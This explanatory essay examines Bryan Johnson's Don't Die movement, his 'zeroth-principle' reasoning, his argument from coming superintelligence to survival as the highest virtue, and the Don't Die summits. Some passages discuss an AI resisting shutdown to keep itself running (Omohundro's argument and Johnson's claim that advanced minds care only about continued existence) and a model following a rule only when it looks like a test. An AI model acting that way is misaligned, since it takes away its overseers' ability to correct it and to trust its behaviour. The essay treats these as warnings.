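# Bryan Johnson's Don't Die movement: its zeroth-principle reasoning, its summits and its claim to be a religion

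## What is Don't Die, and what does Johnson mean by zeroth-principle thinking?

The American technology entrepreneur Bryan Johnson uses the name Don't Die for a goal, the philosophy he has built around it and the movement that promotes both. Payton (2023), in *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again*, reports the four-part version that Johnson gave at a conference that July: don't die, don't kill each other, don't destroy the planet, and don't underestimate aligning with AI. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Johnson believes that we are close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He presents everything else he does, including the health regimen that made him famous, as preparation for it.

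Johnson, who grew up Mormon in Utah, founded the payments company Braintree in 2007. Braintree bought the payment app Venmo, and PayPal bought Braintree in 2013, for $800 million according to the Milken Institute's short biography *Bryan Johnson*. Johnson then put about $54 million of his own money into Kernel, a company that makes brain-measuring helmets, according to The Profile, a newsletter about business figures. The helmet shines laser light into the head to measure changes in blood oxygen, which indicate brain activity. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Bryan Johnson*, an interview from his Kernel years, he recalled pitching 228 investors for the first outside round, of whom one agreed to invest.

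Blueprint followed in 2021 as a personal regimen and later also became a company. Johnson's team measures his organs, checks the results against published research and sets a protocol for food, sleep and exercise, which he follows and doesn't let himself overrule. He calls this living by an algorithm. But in October 2026 he told Mills (2026), in *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI*, that he would never trust his health to an AI. The "algorithm" is a routine of measurements and rules with clinicians behind it and doesn't need an AI model in charge, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to.

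Johnson links Don't Die to a prediction about AI. He told the podcast host Gabrielle Reece that AI would bring discoveries that change human life on a scale nobody can now imagine, and that getting healthy was "the most baby step of them all" in preparing for them. He calls such discoveries zeros and the search for them zeroth-principle thinking.

### The dinners, the box and the dream

Johnson told the origin story of zeroth-principle thinking on the technology podcast First Principles (2024). After selling Braintree, he wanted to do something for the future of humanity but did not know what. So he held twelve dinners around the United States for the smartest people he knew, and asked them to imagine that it was 2050 and say what people had done in 2016 to make the world remarkable. He wrote down every answer, drew a box around the list and forbade himself to work on anything inside it.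 He decided that the answers were only the next steps for existing technologies. But he could hardly think of anything outside the box. One night he went to bed frustrated by the limits of his own intelligence, dreamed of zeroth-principle thinking, and got up and wrote it down.

Johnson has also told the story with a book in place of the dream. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the idea came when he read Charles Seife's *Zero: The Biography of a Dangerous Idea* and learned that people had had to discover the number zero. Both accounts can be true if the book gave him the word and the dream was the moment of realization. In The Knowledge Project's *Bryan Johnson* (2024), he named Seife's book as the biography he goes back to.

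The box rule is the only part of this that someone else could copy, and it is a poor way to choose ideas. An idea is no worse because clever friends also thought of it, and many ideas don't come up at dinner because they are bad. The rule also didn't lead Johnson to a very unusual idea. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Elon Musk was interested in brain interfaces when Kernel was starting, and that the two discussed working together before Musk founded the rival company Neuralink.

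### First principles and zeroth principles

Engineers in Silicon Valley like to argue "from first principles", which means reducing a problem to as few assumptions as they can and reasoning up from there. In *Zeroth Principles Thinking*, an essay that Payton dates to 2021, Johnson doesn't object to this method, but he argues that it always works within a framework that everyone has already accepted. His example is space exploration, where the engineering is hard and worthwhile, but the basic concepts go back to Newton and the people doing it know roughly what their questions are. In a line that The Profile quotes from the essay, he writes that first-principles thinking "rarely uncovers brand new conceptual primitives". A conceptual primitive is a notion that other notions rest on, and a zero is a new conceptual primitive.

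He illustrates the contrast with two fictional detectives. Sherlock Holmes eliminates the impossible and accepts whatever remains, which works if he has a complete list of what could have happened. Dirk Gently, Douglas Adams's "holistic detective", dislikes eliminating the impossible. In a murder case, Holmes would never put time travel on the list, but Gently would leave it there because no one yet knows whether it is impossible.

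### The number zero, worked through

Johnson's founding example is the step from Euclid's geometry to the coordinate geometry named after René Descartes. Euclid's points have no numbers, so a student of Euclid finds where a line crosses a circle by constructing the answer with ruler and compass.

Coordinate geometry begins by picking one point and calling it (0, 0). Two perpendicular number lines run through it, and every other point gets a pair of numbers, x and y, for how far across and how far up it lies. Take a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). By Pythagoras's theorem, a point sits on that circle exactly when x² + y² = 25. Now take the line y = x + 1. A crossing point has to satisfy both equations, so put x + 1 in place of y:

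x² + (x + 1)² = 25

Multiplying this out, subtracting 25 from both sides and halving gives x² + x − 12 = 0, which factors into (x − 3)(x + 4) = 0. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so x is 3 or −4. This shows, without a drawing, that the line meets the circle at (3, 4) and (−4, −3).

In coordinate geometry, zero marks the point from which all distances are measured, with negative numbers on the far side. It also turns the search for a crossing point into a search for numbers that make an expression equal zero. Any equation in x and y now describes a curve, including curves no one had thought of drawing, and geometers can ask questions about them that they could not have put in Euclid's terms. This is what Johnson meant by his remark on First Principles that such ideas change the axes as well as the graph.

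The example is less convincing as history. Johnson argues in the essay that without zero Descartes could never have developed his geometry, and that Europeans would have kept refining Euclid. But Fibonacci's book on Hindu-Arabic numerals, including zero, dates from 1202, and Descartes published his geometry in 1637. Ordinary mathematics advanced for more than four centuries in between, and mathematicians began using letters for unknown quantities. Pierre de Fermat independently developed much the same geometry at about the same time as Descartes, as one would expect if anyone who worked hard enough from existing knowledge could by then have reached the idea.

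His other scientific cases have the same trouble. On First Principles, Johnson said that in 1870 it would have been insane to think invisible germs were killing people in surgery and childbirth. Many doctors did reject the idea, but microscopists had been looking at bacteria since the 1670s, and the surgeon Joseph Lister had published his results with antiseptics in 1867. Special relativity is an even weaker example. Johnson holds that nobody could get from Newton's physics to Einstein's by first-principles thinking, but Einstein's 1905 paper is a clear example of such thinking. It starts from two assumptions (the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion, and everyone measures the same speed of light) and derives the rest. Einstein also changed the framework by giving up the belief that all observers share one clock, so first-principles and zeroth-principle thinking seem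 to have been parts of the same work here.

### Finding a zero, or naming one afterwards

In the essay, Johnson more or less concedes the main difficulty, which is that nobody can aim directly at a zero. He argues that the practical course is to pursue first-principles work until it is exhausted. Beyond that, he offers a question, which The Profile quotes: "What concepts are hiding in plain sight but can't be seen by anyone?"

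The question is a good prompt, but it doesn't help separate promising ideas from worthless ones. The Profile describes the technique as thinking about concepts whose consequences and payoffs are wholly unknown, and at first an idea with an unknown payoff looks just like an idea with none. Many ideas have turned out to have none. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced N-rays, a new form of radiation that dozens of colleagues then also reported seeing, but that did not exist. Dirk Gently's method would not have ruled them out. Johnson's own examples are all successes that he chose long after the event.

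In 1962, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew a similar line between doing research within a framework and replacing it. He also described a warning sign that a framework is failing, which is that results it cannot absorb pile up. Johnson's nearest equivalent comes from his later audiobook *Zeroism*. According to Summify's *Zeroism*, a summary of the recording, he recommends asking what must stay true for a belief to remain true, what new thing would make it false, and what surprise would change the question altogether. These questions would help someone notice that a framework is failing, but they would not supply the next one.

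Johnson made a more modest case for zeroth-principle thinking on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said first-principles thinking suits most of life because it allows faster action with better odds, while the zeroth kind is "expensive and uncertain". But because nobody can put probabilities on zeroth-principle discoveries, he argued, people should keep some room for them in their ordinary thinking. This is sensible advice about where to spend a little attention, but it doesn't support any particular conclusion reached through such thinking, including Don't Die.

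### AlphaGo and the rules of Go

Johnson's most frequent example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He explained it to Gabrielle Reece with a line that goes back to the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer: talent hits a target no one else can hit, and genius hits a target no one else can see. AlphaGo's moves had always been legal, but humans had not played them.

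His phrase for the effect, thinking "from an alternate dimension", also comes from Go, though he seems to connect it with the wrong games. In the essay, Johnson applies it to a game against the best human player. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) attributes it to Jonathan Hop, an enthusiast who reviewed games on YouTube and was describing the games AlphaGo played against itself.

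AlphaGo fits only a loose version of the definition, in which a zero is any concept that the experts had overlooked. It found some of these, but none that changed the framework, as a stricter version would require. Go's board, rules and way of winning stayed fixed, and Johnson himself notes in the essay that Go is a finite game in which nothing is hidden.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, is a bigger problem for the theory. DeepMind gave it only the rules of Go, with no human games or advice. A neural network learned to predict the program's own moves and the winner of its own games. A search used those predictions to pick stronger moves, which became the next round of training material. After 40 days, Discover reports, it was arguably the best Go player ever, and the version that had beaten Lee could not win a single game against it. DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had learned the fundamentals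 of human Go by itself, along with "non-standard strategies beyond the scope of traditional Go knowledge". Johnson defines first-principles thinking as making a minimum of assumptions inside an accepted framework. AlphaGo Zero fits that definition, yet it produced the sort of move that he calls a zero.

### The 2023 forecast and the mathematics of 2026

At the 2023 conference Johnson based a prediction on the Go example. Payton quotes him as saying that zeros "typically come about every couple centuries", but that people were about to apply AI to every field, and the new ideas would come faster than ever before and "bend our reality". He had given his reasoning earlier, on the Lex Fridman Podcast: AlphaGo shows that computation can yield such ideas, and intelligence is becoming very cheap to produce, so there will be more of them. His baseline is imprecise, because germ theory and special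 relativity, both on his own list, are about forty years apart, and he gives no rule for counting. Still, mathematics in the autumn of 2026 offers about as fair a test of the prediction as there is likely to be.

It does very well on pace. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025.

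It is harder to say whether any of these results is a zero. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a whole class of notoriously difficult problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, says the proof contains a completely new construction. In November another OpenAI proof showed that the fastest possible way to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For tables of 10,000 by 10,000 that means, constant factors aside, a billion steps where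 the schoolbook method takes a trillion. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

Human researchers had posed both questions long before AI answered them, and in the same terms. In the language Johnson borrows from Schopenhauer, answering them took talent, because everyone could see the targets but no one could hit them. The new construction in the Unique Games proof is the better candidate for a zeroth-principle idea, because a method can prove useful beyond the problem it was devised for, as the number zero did beyond bookkeeping. It may take years to find out whether this one does. So far, the forecast holds for the speed at which AI answers hard questions, but these two proofs have not yet produced new concepts that change how anyone understands reality.

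### Zeroism, Gen Zero and a man called Zero

In the essay, a zero is an idea, but by January 2024 Johnson had expanded the term into a worldview. *Zeroism* (Johnson, 2024), a 74-minute audiobook, presents the philosophy behind both Blueprint and Don't Die. It responds to the dangers of AI that improves unpredictably, a threatened biosphere, and human conflict. Johnson argues that the past is no longer much of a guide to the future and that people must act bravely without it.

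Johnson also uses "zero" for a person. He described himself to Thought Economics, an interview site, as the pioneering zero, the first integration of a human with technology. He published the book *Don't Die* under the name Zero and gave this author a mock biography, in which Zero was the first human to live past five hundred and died in 2478 under the last bus still running on Earth. Those dates make Zero about the same age as Johnson, who was 45 in the summer of 2023. In the story, a dying man called Scribe gathers friends he has not seen since a terrible climb on Kilimanjaro, and they argue until they reach a plan for humanity. The friends are parts of Johnson. On The Knowledge Project he named several, including Depression, Dark Humor and Evening Bryan, the tired self who used to overeat at night.

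*Immortality-seeking tech mogul says new 'Gen Zero' of humanity will transcend* (Hall, 2024) quotes Johnson's description of "Gen Zero" from another podcast that January. He described people of many nations who are willing to let go of all human norms, customs and thought, and to face the future as an "absolute blank slate". He admitted that this was the most challenging thing anyone could do, and thought it explained much of the hostility he meets. The idea also fits poorly with the name of his movement, because a truly blank slate would leave open whether to go on living, the one question Johnson treats as settled.

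## How does Johnson get from superintelligence to Don't Die, and does the argument hold?

Johnson usually makes his case for Don't Die in conversation. At dinners in his house, he takes guests through five set stages over about two and a half hours. In June 2024, he led the host of First Principles through part of the routine.

Johnson began by asking the host whether he would follow an algorithm's exact instructions for eating, sleeping and exercise if it could give him the best physical, mental and spiritual health of his life. The host wanted to know what else he would be giving up, and settled on a cautious "maybe no". Johnson then asked him to imagine that people in the 25th century were watching, and what they would conclude about the intelligence and morals of a Homo sapiens who gave that answer. The host guessed that they would see a man relying on his own limited understanding of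 what was good for him.

Johnson wants his guests to notice beliefs they don't know they hold and examine them from outside. The exercise achieves this quite well, but Johnson biases it by assuming that the algorithm works. Outside a thought experiment, the host asked the right question, because a system that pursues one goal very effectively may sacrifice whatever its designers forgot to mention. Much of AI alignment is an attempt to prevent that.

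### The argument step by step

Johnson then turns to AI. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. In 20, 50 or 100 years, AI will know more than all people together and will be better at making discoveries.
2. Humans will then stop being the species that knows things, so they can't rely on their present ideas about what to aim for.
3. They can still say one thing with confidence, which is that nobody wants to die right now. It is the only thing everyone agrees on.
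4. If AI is to share humanity's goals, it has to share the one that people agree on.
5. Humanity should therefore put Don't Die first, for itself and for AI, and leave every other aim until survival is secure.

Johnson sums up his conclusion in four rules. The first three are still that people should protect themselves, one another and the planet, but the fourth has changed. The 2023 version that Payton recorded, "Don't underestimate aligning with AI", sounds like advice that people should adapt to the machines. By March 2024 the rule was to align AI with Don't Die, which would have the machines adapt to a human goal and is much closer to what researchers mean by alignment.

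Johnson's prediction about AI is the easiest step to accept, and developments in mathematics in 2026 have made it easier. The argument's problems begin with the conclusions he draws from it. In The Free Press' *How Not to Die in 2025*, an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he imagined asking Homo erectus about the purpose of life. Homo erectus would talk about hunting, gathering and moving the tribe, and could say nothing about antibiotics or quantum mechanics. Johnson argued that people today are "equally as primitive" compared with what is coming.

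Homo erectus couldn't have predicted antibiotics, but if he had said that food, safety, healthy children and company are good, he would have been right, and he would still be right a million years later. People who can't predict future technology can still know some of what is good for them. They can be at least as sure that almost nobody wants to be tortured right now as that almost nobody wants to die right now, so Don't Die is not the only candidate for a shared goal.

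The First Principles host said that asking people what to do about superintelligence is like asking a pet rabbit how best to care for a pet rabbit. The analogy is good, and it works against Johnson. Anyone who has seen a rabbit run from a dog knows that it doesn't want to die, but an owner who knew only that could keep the rabbit alive for years in a bare cage.

Alignment also does not require a goal that everyone shares. People who disagree about nearly everything live together under courts, contracts and elections, and developers could try to build AI that respects such procedures. Johnson would need to explain why unanimity matters so much more for AI than for government.

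### Nobody wants to die right now

Johnson is careful to claim only that everyone agrees on not dying right now. He told First Principles that people don't agree on not dying in twenty years, since they smoke and take risks.

That is a large concession, because Don't Die as he practises it is a programme for the next twenty years and beyond. He tries to close the gap by equating wanting to live for tomorrow with wanting to live forever, since tomorrow always has something interesting in it. But a person can have the first desire without the second. A guest at a good party may want to stay another hour every time she looks at the clock, without ever wanting the party to go on forever. A smoker can wish every day to be alive tomorrow and never want to give up cigarettes for the sake of his seventies.

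Even the claim about this moment has exceptions. Some people take their own lives, and some terminally ill patients ask doctors to help them die. *Don't Die Can Be Good But Thriving Is Always Better* (Cannon, 2025) adds the parent who dies to save a child and the soldier who dies for a country. Lincoln Cannon, who has known Johnson for years, is a Mormon transhumanist, meaning he hopes technology will carry people beyond present human limits. His cases matter because people who make such sacrifices have often thought carefully about death.

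Johnson discussed the soldier with the investor and podcast host Harry Stebbings in March 2024. He said that if nations came to seem less important, dying for one would stop looking heroic, and the soldier would lose the whole basis of his identity. This might explain why a soldier would resist Don't Die, but it doesn't apply to the parent, because few people expect children to come to seem less important.

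Johnson also has a more general answer. When a man in a discussion group told him that he was okay with dying, Johnson replied that the man could only say so because he was not dead. A person does have to be alive to hold an opinion, but that doesn't make staying alive more important than everything they have opinions about, just as needing oxygen doesn't make oxygen the purpose of life.

### "Existence is the highest virtue"

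By late 2025 Johnson had turned the shared wish into a moral doctrine. In Bankless' *Don't Die, Beating Entropy, AI Alignment & The Two-Species Future* (2025), a cryptocurrency podcast interview, he called Don't Die a new moral philosophy in which "existence itself is the highest virtue", ahead of profit, status and power. Rude Vulture's *AI Will Give Humanity an Identity Crisis, Longevity Guru Bryan Johnson Predicts* quotes him tying the doctrine to the moment when a species gives birth to superintelligence. He said there that people could stay as competitive as they are if they would "just get the objective function correct". An objective function is the quantity a computer program is designed to maximize or minimize.

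One of the Bankless hosts asked Johnson whether he meant the individual's existence or humanity's, and he said both. But the reasons for protecting them are different. Extinction is permanent, and if people don't yet know what is worth wanting, they have a very good reason to keep the species going until they find out. When the other host suggested that not dying was a way to buy time, Johnson said "Exactly right". This is his best argument, but it makes survival valuable for what it may lead to, which isn't enough to make it the highest virtue. It also has little bearing on any one person's lifespan. A firefighter who goes into a burning building risks breaking the first of the four rules to serve the others, and Johnson gives no order of priority among them.

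Johnson doesn't say exactly what counts as continuing to exist, either. Mills reports that Johnson is training AI agents on his brain and personality and is open to continuing in that form if his body fails, though he would strongly prefer to stay as he is. An AI ordered to keep people in existence would need instructions on whether a copy counts.

Besides his observation about people, Johnson makes a prediction about advanced minds. He told Stebbings that once intelligence becomes capable enough, "the only thing intelligence cares about is continued existence". On Bankless he said that a newly superintelligent being would have one enemy, entropy, the tendency of ordered things to run down. It would secure its survival first, then decide what to do with its existence. As support, he pointed out that people already repair their cars and their bodies.

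AI researchers know a more modest version of the idea. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. Survival here is only a means to other goals, and Omohundro meant the argument as a warning. A machine that resists being switched off is one of the main things alignment researchers hope to avoid. If Johnson is right and a superintelligence cares only about its own survival, it has no particular reason to care about ours.

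### The view from the year 2500

Johnson thinks zeroth-principle ideas can't be foreseen, but he still trusts a forecast about the 25th century. His reason, he told Stebbings, is that people can know immediate things with high certainty and long-term things with reasonable certainty, but in the middle there is only fog. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence is one year away or twenty, and an outsider can't tell who is right. It is much safer to say that computers will be far more capable in a few hundred years.

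This is sensible for a steady trend. You can know that a bath will fill if the tap stays on without knowing when. But Johnson also forecasts values. On Bankless, he suggested that people in 2500 would see the late 2020s and early 2030s as the time when humans worked out that existence was the highest virtue. Religion World (2025), an Indian news site, reports that he imagines them crediting Don't Die with humanity's survival and merger with AI.

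Morality doesn't change at a steady rate, and Johnson seems to know this. Later in the Stebbings interview he said of the future, "We don't know what our values are going to be." He compares his method to a person in the 15th century trying to understand the world with the wisdom of the 21st. A European who tried that in 1425 would probably have imagined future judges who shared his faith and wanted to know whether he had saved his soul. Johnson made much the same point when Stebbings asked him about the meaning of life. He said that if people were asked that question every year for five hundred years, their answers would reflect only their time and place. His own picture of 2500, in which people have come to share the views of a longevity entrepreneur in 2025, seems to reflect his own time and place too.

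The method also leaves out the danger it is supposed to address. Johnson told Stebbings that he was assuming we still exist in the 25th century and setting annihilation aside. Any descendants who look back on us will exist because humanity survived, whether through Don't Die, careful engineering or luck, so we can't learn which of these to rely on by imagining their approval.

Johnson also has a more personal use for the exercise. In the Mormon church, he had wanted the approval of the people around him. After he left, he decided to care about being liked by people in the 25th century instead, and he found this the most liberating thought experiment of his life. It may well help someone put up with ridicule, but it doesn't show that their views are right.

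### Putting Don't Die into a machine

Even if everyone accepted the goal, someone would still have to get it into an AI system. Johnson claimed in a March 2025 thread on X, quoted in BroBible's *Tech Multimillionaire Who Is Trying To Live Forever*, that no existing ideology solves AI alignment and that humanity risks extinction without a unifying framework. Jessica Hamzelou of *MIT Technology Review* then asked him how he would make sure that AI models protect human life. He said he was talking to a lot of AI researchers, and that developers could give "communities of AIs" ways to resolve conflict that don't end in death.

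His other proposal is to teach AI by example. In his "four layers" post of October 2025, Johnson wrote that AI will learn from how people live. The following month, he told Bankless that people should practise Don't Die "as examples to AI".

This idea has some merit, because today's language models learn first from an enormous quantity of human writing. But that writing, from ancient epics to last week's messages to doctors, is already full of people who don't want to die, so if their example were enough, no more would be needed. It also includes accounts of every recorded war, and a few thousand people keeping a regular bedtime will not noticeably change the overall mix. After this first stage, developers train a model further on behaviour they choose, which affects how it acts far more. An AI can also learn exactly what people value without coming to value it, much as a con man knows what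 his victims want.

Teaching AIs to settle conflicts without killing is a better start, because that behaviour can at least be trained and tested. It is harder to find out whether a model has adopted the rule or follows it only when a situation looks like a test, and Johnson has not proposed a way to do so.

Johnson comes closest to a usable measure with what he calls a die score. He told First Principles that two cigarettes shorten life by 30 minutes, and that a school lunch of pizza, chocolate milk and canned vegetables might, for the sake of argument, score 7 minutes. At that rate, a child who ate the lunch 180 days a year for 13 years would lose 16,380 minutes, or a little over 11 days. Johnson would also like to calculate die scores for coral reefs and international relations, and have people compete for the best ones.

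Scoring things by the minutes of life they take away is quite a good way to argue about school lunches, but it would be alarming as an instruction to a superintelligence. Mountaineering, motorcycles and late nights all take minutes away, and the score doesn't measure what a person does with the rest, so the easiest way to improve it might be to keep everyone indoors.

No AI laboratory or well-known AI researcher appears to have publicly adopted Don't Die as a goal for AI systems, although Johnson is in group chats with some AI company chief executives, according to Mills. One of the Bankless hosts asked Johnson whether Don't Die would help prevent the outcome predicted by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks superintelligent AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Johnson called Yudkowsky an earnest friend, said that nobody knows whether he is right, and returned to talking about Homo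 erectus.

Exchanges like this make Gary Marcus's criticism hard to dismiss. In *Technology Review jumps the shark*, the cognitive scientist attacked the Hamzelou interview for never discussing how a new religion would defend anyone against superintelligent AI. He wrote that Johnson offers platitudes "in lieu of a real plan". Marcus also thought that a man who had given himself over to an algorithm was a poor choice to lead a resistance to AI. This second criticism is weaker, because the algorithm is only Johnson's health routine and he isn't proposing to resist AI.

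The best reply to Marcus is one Johnson had given Stebbings a year earlier. Johnson said democracy began as one basic idea, that representatives should replace a monarch, and raised thousands of questions that people are still answering two hundred years later. If people get the basic concept of Don't Die, he said, the questions about it can follow in the same way.

But the founders of the United States went beyond the basic concept. The constitution they drafted in 1787 set out who would elect whom, for how many years, and who could overrule them. Johnson has nothing comparable for AI. He also believes superintelligence is close, which would leave much less than two hundred years to work out the details.

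### Survival and thriving

Cannon's main objection would remain even if Johnson had a plan. He calls Johnson's work momentous and agrees that you have to survive to achieve anything else. But surviving only lets you play the game, he writes, and "all of the points come from thriving". He also argues that some things are worse than death. Cannon's father died of his third cancer at 47, wasted by the disease and its treatments, and Cannon thinks death was better than more suffering. His other example is *The Matrix*, in which humanity survives into an age of superintelligence as raw material for the machines.

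Johnson has more than one answer to this. When Weiss suggested that he was missing the things that make life worth living, he replied that nobody knows enough to say what a beautiful life is. Earlier in that interview, he had said he would first make sure she was alive to ask such questions, and that "Once you exist, the most important goal is to still exist." In *I'm in the same lineage as Jesus*, Cleave (2026) quotes a blunter reply from a *Telegraph* interview: "Why do I need to defend that life is good?"

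The appeal to ignorance is the best of these arguments. People have fought terrible wars over what a good life is, and there are good reasons to keep everyone alive while they argue about it. Cannon's alternative doesn't settle the question either. He defines thriving as achieving your goals, whatever they are. That is universal by definition, but an AI couldn't use it to decide what to do when one person's goals conflict with another's.

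Still, Cannon is right about the priority. One plan for AI might carry a 2 percent risk of extinction and leave people free afterwards, while another carries a 1.9 percent risk and puts everyone under a dictator who never dies. If existence is the highest virtue, the second plan is better. Hardly anyone would choose it, because most people will accept a slightly higher risk of death for a much better life, as they do when they drive to see a friend. Johnson asks why he must defend the claim that life is good, but this doesn't answer the objection, which is about lives that are not good.

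The Bankless hosts raised a problem close to that of the immortal dictator when they asked what would happen if Vladimir Putin never died. Johnson thought this was one of the easier problems. He said societies could use term limits, tax large fortunes at intervals, and perhaps rejuvenate the old so that they became open-minded again. When the hosts replied that these are the problems that cause wars, Johnson said he would rather face them than be dead.

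The prospect of an empty life troubled him even less. He asked the hosts to imagine an existence with "nowhere to go, nothing to do, no one to become". One said it felt like jail. Johnson agreed that nothing could offend our sensibilities more, and suggested trying it for a month.

The hosts also asked whether any earlier moral philosophy had put existence at the center. Johnson mentioned human rights and religion, but Thomas Hobbes came much closer. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people share no single highest good, but that they do fear death, and that this fear gives them reason to make peace. Unlike Johnson, he explained how they should do it, by submitting to a ruler with almost unlimited power. Later in the century, John Locke answered the defenders of absolute rule that nobody would be foolish enough to protect themselves from their neighbors by accepting the greater danger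 of an absolute ruler.

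## How did Johnson turn the idea into a movement, and how far has it spread?

Johnson first spread Don't Die by inviting people to dinner. Kim Kardashian and the podcaster and neuroscientist Andrew Huberman came in June 2024 (Mikhail, 2024, *Longevity investor Bryan Johnson hosted Kim Kardashian and neuroscientist Andrew Huberman*). *I Dined with Bryan Johnson and Didn't Die*, a science journalist's article for the longevity site Lifespan.io, describes another dinner with about 30 guests. The guests toasted with shots of Johnson's olive oil, ate a pink pudding of nuts and berries, and introduced one another. Then Johnson took them through his questions about algorithms and the 25th century.

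Johnson told the journalist that he had never got anyone to understand Don't Die without this talk. He had written a 35-page guide so that other people could host the evening, and he hoped there would eventually be a million such dinners. With 30 guests each, they would reach 30 million people, or about one in 270 worldwide. The talk would have to work every time for all of those guests to understand Don't Die, and the journalist enjoyed it very much but still couldn't entirely grasp the idea.

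The Netflix documentary *Don't Die: The Man Who Wants to Live Forever*, directed by Chris Smith, came out in January 2025. The journalist Ashlee Vance, who worked on it with Smith, recalls on his podcast Core Memory that his January 2023 article had already made Johnson famous. By the time the film came out, the movement had local meetups, a phone app and a form of "citizenship". Citizens pledge, in Dylan Thomas's words, to "rage, rage against the dying of the light", and receive a Don't Die passport.

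The Don't Die Summits are ticketed, day-long events with talks, health tests and products. The first two took place in San Francisco and Singapore in September 2024, according to a Straits Times report carried by Magzter. Los Angeles followed on January 18, 2025, New York on February 15 and Miami, which seems to have been the last, in March. Johnson spoke at a summit in Stockholm that June, but it was another organiser's event, according to AFP's *Anti-ageing guru Bryan Johnson preaches to Stockholm VIPs* (2025).

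### A day in Los Angeles

The fullest account of a summit is Men's Health's *Grim reapers, super veggies, and stem cell IVs*, by a former Olympic fencer who spent ten hours at the one in Los Angeles. General tickets cost $249 and premium ones $599. VIP tickets cost $1,499 and included dinner with Johnson the night before.

The day began at 10:30 with an hour-long rave, where a staff member danced in a Grim Reaper costume. Johnson, shirtless and sweating, then told the crowd they were there to become friends, and spent half an hour explaining the day and promoting the stalls upstairs. Lunch was lentils, vegetables and garlic chicken.

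At one o'clock about a hundred people took a "biological age test" of seven physical exercises. They did push-ups for a minute, balanced with their eyes closed, and caught a falling ruler to measure their reactions. The ruler gave a distance in centimetres, but the Don't Die app required a time in seconds, which can be calculated from the distance (a 20-centimetre drop takes about 0.2 seconds). The reporter and his partner asked a member of staff, who shrugged, so they guessed. The app gave the reporter a biological age of 38, three years below his real age, and his partner, a 52-year-old in the Coast Guard, 59.

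In *How I Didn't Die*, Maya Vinokour (2025) recounts doing two push-ups at the New York summit and stopping, partly because she didn't want to get sweaty so early in the day. She was 38, and the app gave her age as 53.3. A test like this measures fitness and willingness to do push-ups, so calling the result an age is a stretch.

Johnson's keynote in Los Angeles started at two. He gave advice on sleep, food, exercise and posture, and said that people could get 80 percent of the benefit from 20 percent of his regimen. He spent about ten minutes on the app, the summits and the pledge. Mike Mallin, Blueprint's chief medical officer, joined him for 45 minutes on women's health. Visitors then had two hours to try a $500 light mask, a $19,000 massage device or a $125,000 pressurised oxygen chamber. The final panel, at five, was about how to tell an evidence-based treatment from marketing, and would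 have been more useful before visitors spent the afternoon at the stalls. Only a couple of hundred people were left by then, and they finished by singing "Don't Stop Believin'".

None of these sessions was about AI. Johnson explained superintelligence to the reporter in a video call after the event. Vinokour's account of the New York schedule includes a lecture on habits, a session in which experts criticised people's health routines, a singalong and a dance party. NDTV's *Inside Bryan Johnson's 'Don't Die Summit'* (2025) describes the New York panels as mainly about Johnson's measurements and protocols. Visitors were more likely to come across AI at the stalls, where one company used a cartoon frog to advertise an AI diagnostician called Dr. Pepe.

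### Health first, philosophy later

This is Johnson's strategy, though it is odd for a movement whose founder says that everything he does is preparation for superintelligence. He told the Lifespan.io journalist that he could achieve more by helping hundreds of millions of people to sleep, eat and exercise properly, and by offering billions a philosophy, than by paying for a single drug or study. He thinks most people feel powerless about AI and climate change but can decide when to go to bed. He argued that someone who starts eating well will notice what the school is feeding their child, and will gradually see politics and the planet in the same way.

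A well-known 1966 experiment gives some support to the general idea. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser found that Californians who had agreed to display a tiny sign about safe driving were much more willing, two weeks later, to have a huge one on their lawn. But an early bedtime is further from a theory of what superintelligence should value than a small sign is from a large one, and people can easily stop after the first step, just as many take up yoga without becoming Hindus.

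Most of the people reporters met at the summits seem to have stopped there. A dietician in Los Angeles supported longevity but doubted that she agreed with everlasting life, since everything has a cycle. A gondolier said that living forever is usually a punishment in mythology. An anaesthetist had come because his patients kept asking about longevity treatments. In New York, a venture capitalist told Mikhail, in *Behind the scenes of this tech millionaire's 'Don't Die' summit*, that he was looking for "cultural movements" to invest in. One of Vinokour's neighbours did connect longevity with AI, but in the opposite direction to the one Johnson describes. He was led to Blueprint by Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, which he took to present long life as a defence against being made obsolete by technology.

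These are only a handful of people, and reporters naturally quote unusual people such as the gondolier. But Johnson also kept much of the philosophy for the guests who had paid most and left it out of the $249 ticket, which is strange if it is meant for billions of people. At the VIP reception that ended the Los Angeles summit, he said he wanted Don't Die to be as influential as democracy, capitalism or any religion. In Miami he presented it as a religion to VIPs in a private part of an aquarium. Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post was there and described it in *Just being well is not enough*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

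### What the reporters thought

Despite their different tones, Vinokour and the Men's Health writer both found most of the health advice sensible and familiar, and the day too expensive for what it offered. Some customers also thought it was overpriced. Vinokour met a group of wellness professionals with $700 premium tickets, one of whom said that all she had got for the money was a front-row view of Johnson's dyed hair.

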